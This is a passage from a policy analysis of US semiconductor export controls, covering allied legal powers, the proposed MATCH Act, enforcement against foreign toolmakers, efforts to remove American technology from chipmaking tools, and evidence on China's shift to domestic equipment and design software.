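A bargain is possible only if allies have the legal power to keep their side of it, and Allen and Goldston found that they generally do. The table is based on their study and shows allies' legal powers as of early 2025.

| Country | Can it control tools that the four regimes do not list? | Can it restrict named buyers? | Controls on chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
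| Netherlands | Yes | Only through EU sanctions | Advanced tools from 2023; more lithography machines from September 2024; measuring and testing equipment from April 2025 |
| Germany | Yes | Only through EU sanctions | Wafer inspection and dry etching equipment from July 2024 |
| Japan | Yes | Mainly over weapons of mass destruction | 23 types of tool from July 2023; further tools announced in January 2025 |
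| South Korea | Yes | In limited cases | None that US officials considered equivalent |

The German entry corrects the 2024 report, which lists Germany among the countries without similar controls. The Netherlands has tightened its rules several times since 2023 (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

Most of the remaining gaps are in allied law. None of these countries has anything like the direct product rule. Dutch and German controls apply in principle to every destination, so officials must decide case by case whether to refuse exports to China. The European Union can oblige its members to require a licence, but it cannot stop them from approving every request. Allied laws also do not stop engineers from servicing advanced chip factories in China unless the work falls under older rules on weapons. US law has restricted such work by Americans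 since October 2022.

In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no extraterritorial rule to stop them. If allies agreed only to control the same goods, companies could get around the controls in the same way. For Reinsch's proposal to work, allies might have to adopt the kind of rule they object to, or at least tolerate the American one as a backstop.

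Negotiation also takes time. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls started in July and the Dutch ones in September. That June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Allen and Goldston conclude that weak legal powers cannot fully explain the delay, and that either American diplomacy or the allies' willingness fell short.

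### Acting without consent

Some supporters of tougher controls think the United States can manage without allied consent because foreign companies will obey anyway. There is evidence for this. The 2020 rule could reach chips that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made for Huawei. BIS also penalised Seagate, a hard-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, over drives it made in Singapore and sold to Huawei, a case for which Teter cites a figure of $300 million. But Seagate has its main offices in California, which makes it an easier target than a Japanese toolmaker with little American business.

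The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would test this view on a larger scale. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools with Washington's. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua. The bill combines two of the policies in Reinsch's 2024 report, pressure on allies and a wider US rule, and would leave officials less room to hesitate.

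Negotiators have softened the bill's limits on servicing restricted tools in China. ASML and others would need US permission for this work, which an earlier version would have banned outright, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal also reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. The bank JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to Yeh An-ting (2026) in *US Congress Pushes MATCH Act*, a Chinese-language article. Such losses would be large, but ASML earns about four fifths of its revenue outside China and might still prefer them to a fight with Washington.

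European governments have reacted much as they did in 1982. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Both men objected to coercion, and the Netherlands still runs its own export controls. This leaves room for the sort of agreement Reinsch favours, although a 150-day deadline allows little time for the long slog he predicted.

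The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the plan needed, and Yeh expects a final vote before the year-end recess. Sjoerdsma has told parliament that the Dutch government will ask the US administration not to enforce the act if it passes.

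## Do the controls weaken as firms remove American technology?

The direct product and de minimis rules apply only to products that are made with American technology or contain it, so companies can in principle avoid the rules by not using it. In their November 2024 report on chipmaking tools, Reinsch and colleagues wrote that the United States struggles to enforce the rules on foreign sellers, that foreign toolmakers are removing American parts from their machines, and that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones.

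These claims imply different effects on the controls. Poor enforcement doesn't change what the law covers, and a better-staffed agency might improve enforcement. When a foreign toolmaker removes American parts, the law may cover fewer products. When a Chinese factory buys a Chinese tool, the law still covers the same foreign products, but there are fewer sales for it to block.

### Enforcement on foreign sellers

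Several unnamed US toolmakers told Reinsch and his colleagues that the extraterritorial rules were not stopping foreign competitors from replacing them in Chinese factories. The toolmakers had an interest in saying so. Reinsch and his colleagues concede that public evidence is limited and turn to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study for support.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to suppliers after BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Non-US suppliers earned more revenue afterwards. Their profits also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Reinsch and colleagues leave out that caveat when they quote the result.

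Reinsch and colleagues reasoned that the rules must have covered some of these suppliers, so rising revenue suggested that Washington was applying the rules less strictly to foreign firms. The study can't establish this because it classed all non-US firms as exempt, including any that the rules covered. Sellers that were in fact exempt could account for the whole gain. Most of the listed companies were in telecommunications, transportation and electronic equipment, so the result is not specific to chipmaking tools.

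Another, simpler explanation for what the US toolmakers saw is that many foreign sales were still legal in November 2024, when BIS had not yet issued its direct product rules for chipmaking tools. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a congressional investigation found Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion on tools from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, "without breaking the law". Better enforcement would not close this gap in the rules' coverage.

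The investigation does support the complaint about lost sales. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), foreign toolmakers earned much more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) reports that from 2022 to 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that were off limits to US firms, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. But ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which the big American toolmakers do not make, so some of that growth cannot have come from sales they lost. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, so a separate figure for it would be better evidence.

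McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks extraterritorial rules work where BIS applies them. US toolmakers had been supplying some listed Chinese factories from subsidiaries abroad. They slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months after BIS closed that route in December 2024. The slowdown is encouraging for the rule's supporters, but it covers only three months, and American companies are the easiest for BIS to punish.

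Enforcement is harder when the buyer hides its identity or purpose. McGuire describes factories linked to Huawei that are not on the Entity List, some across the street from factories that are. A foreign supplier might lawfully deliver a machine to an unlisted factory and have no way of knowing whether it stays there.

### Taking out the American parts

The evidence that foreign toolmakers are redesigning their machines is weaker. One person told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was removing US components and advertising its products as outside US authority, and suggested that the practice was widespread. Others in the industry said foreign suppliers were using their non-US parts as a selling point. Reinsch and colleagues do not name the company or their informant, or say how much American content the company removed.

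Gregory Allen, a CSIS colleague who is far more favourable to the controls, provides some supporting evidence. Industry sources told him, for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove all US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. A Japanese executive said his company would build separate supply chains for an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. These accounts are anecdotal, but Allen had no reason to look for evidence that the controls were backfiring. Removing American staff also avoids a separate rule that restricts US citizens from supporting advanced Chinese factories.

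Whether a redesign succeeds depends on which test it has to pass. The de minimis rule counts American parts, which firms can often replace. McGuire notes that toolmakers often design their machines to accept subcomponents from competing suppliers.

The direct product rule of December 2024 is much harder to escape, because it also covers a tool that contains a chip made with American equipment. McGuire calls it "nearly impossible" to design around. He argues that every tool contains an advanced chip and that nobody can make such chips without US technology, so a toolmaker would have to remove that technology from the entire chip supply chain. He thinks only China is trying to do that.

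Reinsch and colleagues may have been right that some foreign toolmakers could avoid the tests in force at the time. The new rule would cover most tools redesigned to avoid those tests. But it exempts exports from Japan, so it does not affect the Japanese company they describe unless the exemption ends, which could happen under the MATCH Act.

McGuire's argument also depends on the kind of chip a tool needs. He estimates that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004. A toolmaker whose machines could run on chips that old could in theory buy them from such a factory and escape the rule. It would have to replace every newer chip in its machines, and neither McGuire nor Reinsch and colleagues report a company that has done so. But China's efforts to replace American tools could eventually weaken the rule in this way.

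### American toolmakers abroad

US companies can also respond by moving their factories abroad. In 2022, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that the overseas share of Applied Materials' reported floor space rose from 13 to 40 percent between 2005 and 2020, and KLA's from zero to 67 percent. The companies mostly gave reasons that predated the recent controls, such as being near Asian customers, hiring engineers, or keeping businesses they had bought. None publicly blamed trade tensions, although the three largest had told investors that they could supply restricted Chinese chipmakers from overseas plants if necessary.

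Later figures make the controls look more important. Allen compared the three companies' tool sales in China with total US exports of such tools to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 1.5 times in 2020, but 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that much of the change began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from US soil.

Such moves make the United States more dependent on the direct product rule to control the same machines. CSET concluded that extraterritorial controls could stop such shipments in the short run but would give companies a reason to design out US technology in the long run. It therefore recommended joint controls with allies, as Reinsch does.

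### What Chinese factories buy

The most striking evidence in the 2024 report for the claim that Chinese buyers are replacing American suppliers is China's "localisation rate", the share of chipmaking tools that it makes at home. Reinsch and colleagues put the rate at 21 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2023, but other estimates for 2023 are much lower.

| Measure of Chinese toolmakers' position at home | Period | Share | Given by |
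|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation rate | 2022 | 21 percent | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Localisation rate | 2023 | 40 percent | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Equipment tenders from Chinese foundries | January to August 2023 | 47 percent | Huatai Securities, cited by Reinsch and colleagues |
| Value of tools bought by customers operating in China | 2023 | 9.6 percent | Allen |
| Domestic market share | Around 2023 | 15 percent | Sanford Bernstein, cited by Allen |
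| Domestic market share | 2023 | 14 percent | McGuire |

The measures differ, which probably explains part of the gap. Chinese tools are cheaper than foreign ones, so they would make up a larger share of machines or tenders than of spending. Reinsch and colleagues do not say whether their 40 percent is a share of machines, tenders or spending. Their argument about lost American revenue depends on the share of spending, which was probably no more than 15 percent.

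There is less doubt that Chinese chipmakers are shifting toward domestic tools. McGuire says that Chinese toolmakers' market share more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. Reinsch and colleagues consider Naura and AMEC the main winners. In 2023, Naura's sales rose by about 50 percent and AMEC's by about 32 percent. Some companies told Reinsch and colleagues that Chinese officials were ordering chipmakers to buy most of their equipment from an approved list of domestic suppliers, even where the tools were worse.

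American sales to China also grew over this period. The three leading US toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of tools there in 2024, according to McGuire. Reinsch and colleagues reply that the whole market was growing and that American companies would have sold more without the controls. This is plausible, but it rests on what the companies told them.

Stockpiling makes the sales figures hard to use as evidence for either answer. Chinese factories bought foreign machines early because they expected tighter rules, and in July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, predicted that purchases would soon fall. ASML expects 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, roughly half the share that McGuire gives for the major toolmakers a year earlier. Switching to Chinese machines probably does not explain much of that drop, since China has nothing close to ASML's best products.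 The end of stockpiling and tighter Dutch controls are more likely causes.

Crosignani and colleagues provide better evidence of replacement. They used a database of relationships between companies to compare firms affected by a listing with similar unaffected firms for three years before and after it. Listed Chinese companies ended more relationships with US suppliers than other Chinese companies did, and formed more with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

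The same study found that US suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. After one of their customers was listed, they ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese companies that were not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese customers in general. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that their goods would be resold to listed firms. Reinsch and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that Chinese buyers lost trust in American sellers. Both explanations could be right, because the database records when a relationship ended but not who ended it.

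The affected US suppliers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue and cut about 7 percent of their jobs relative to similar firms. Crosignani and colleagues found no robust fall in capital investment. This counts against the argument that lost sales weaken America's technological lead but does not refute it, because capital investment excludes most research spending. In a version of their paper revised in February 2025, they call their evidence that Chinese companies bought more from non-US suppliers only "suggestive".

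Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure little. They write that public data on how much business has gone to toolmakers from other countries is scarce, and that companies are reluctant to discuss it because of how investors might react. A survey would settle more than further interviews could, and they recommend that the Commerce Department survey US toolmakers and ask, among other things, what share of Chinese tenders those companies win.

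### Whether the controls are to blame

Allen objects that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the United States restricted them. A Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic companies to supply half of the equipment for making chips of 90 to 32 nanometres by 2020, and for China to produce its own EUV machines by 2030. What Allen calls the new era of chip controls began only in April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE.

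Allen adds that China came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the equipment that makes them, without any US export controls to prompt it. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly before and after the controls began, though its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the 2022 and 2023 controls took away American components and expertise that the toolmakers had been using.

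This argument answers the claim that the controls created China's policy, which Reinsch does not make. In his 2024 CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, he wrote that the controls left the policy unchanged but "no doubt accelerated" it. Allen partly agrees and offers one of the best examples. The memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to the company then, but it feared future ones. Allen argues, however, that wanting to replace foreign tools is different from being able to.

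The two therefore disagree mainly about how much the controls have sped China up, and no one has a reliable estimate. They also draw different lessons. Allen thinks no US policy could persuade China to give up, so Washington should make the effort as slow and expensive as possible. McGuire would go further and control every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, which all advanced chip production uses. He argues that delay is working because China's best chipmakers went from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three behind by late 2025, when they still could not make chips better than 7 nanometres at scale. Reinsch and colleagues accept that relaxing the controls would not fully reverse the trend away from American technology, which weakens the case for relaxing them on these grounds alone.

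### Designing around the controls

A Chinese company that cannot replace a controlled machine may find a method that does not need it. Reinsch calls this designing around, as opposed to designing out. In March 2024 Huawei and a partner, SiCarrier, patented a way of using older lithography machines with extra rounds of etching to print finer patterns, which might allow them to make 5-nanometre chips without EUV. Analysts cited by Reinsch and colleagues doubt that the method can produce chips much more advanced than that. It also depends on foreign equipment. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's older immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

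Advanced packaging, which can make several modest chips perform like a better one, provides more examples. In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, Reinsch describes a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip, the Jasminer X4, that stacks processing circuits directly on memory. Techniques like this make it less useful to deny China the most advanced machines, though they do not free a product from the direct product rule if its maker used American equipment.

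Reinsch called the question of whether the controls were causing companies to design out US technology "more of a mystery" than the controls' effects on revenue or Chinese policy. He suspected, however, that later studies in the CSIS series would reach conclusions similar to those of the packaging study.

### Chip-design software

The study of design software did not fully support his view, and its figures help explain why Reinsch and Junusova ranked design-out, the removal of American technology, below workforce shortages and weak enforcement. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (a German-owned firm based in the United States), had about 80 percent of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 90 percent in 2021. Chinese suppliers' share rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 11.5 percent in 2020, but only to 12.5 percent by 2022. Most of that growth came before August 2022, when the United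 States and 41 other countries restricted software for the newest kind of transistor. Chinese firms also lack a complete set of chip design tools, and they spend about $270 million a year on research in an industry that spends $4.6 billion. Some experts think they will need at least another decade to produce leading products.

Software is hard to control for other reasons. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei bought ten-year licences for American chip design tools that work down to 7 nanometres. Export rules stopped the updates and technical support, but Huawei can keep using the copies it has. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted technology through shell companies and buyers in third countries.

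The controls contribute to the workforce problem. Under US law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States has made a "deemed export" and may need a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the wait for a licence discourages companies from hiring people from restricted countries. It also expects the United States to be short of 67,000 chip technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030. American companies may therefore lose engineers because of tight controls before they lose customers, at least in chip design.

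### The dilemma in 2026

In his CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch doubts both sides of the argument. China hawks want to keep American technology at home, and he thinks they wrongly assume that it will always be the best. The opposing camp wants to sell it everywhere so that it becomes the world standard. Reinsch replies that some of it would then reach China and Russia, because sellers fail to check their customers or criminals divert the goods. He also does not expect technical safeguards to solve the problem.

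Reinsch's column lists chips and chipmaking tools as industries where strict controls helped foreign competitors, though two years earlier he had called the matter a mystery and his own report had described the lack of data as a problem. The column also lists communications satellites, but he gives no market shares for them from before and after the controls. Even a fall in the American share would not prove his point, because foreign manufacturers might have caught up anyway, as Allen argues Chinese toolmakers were already trying to do.
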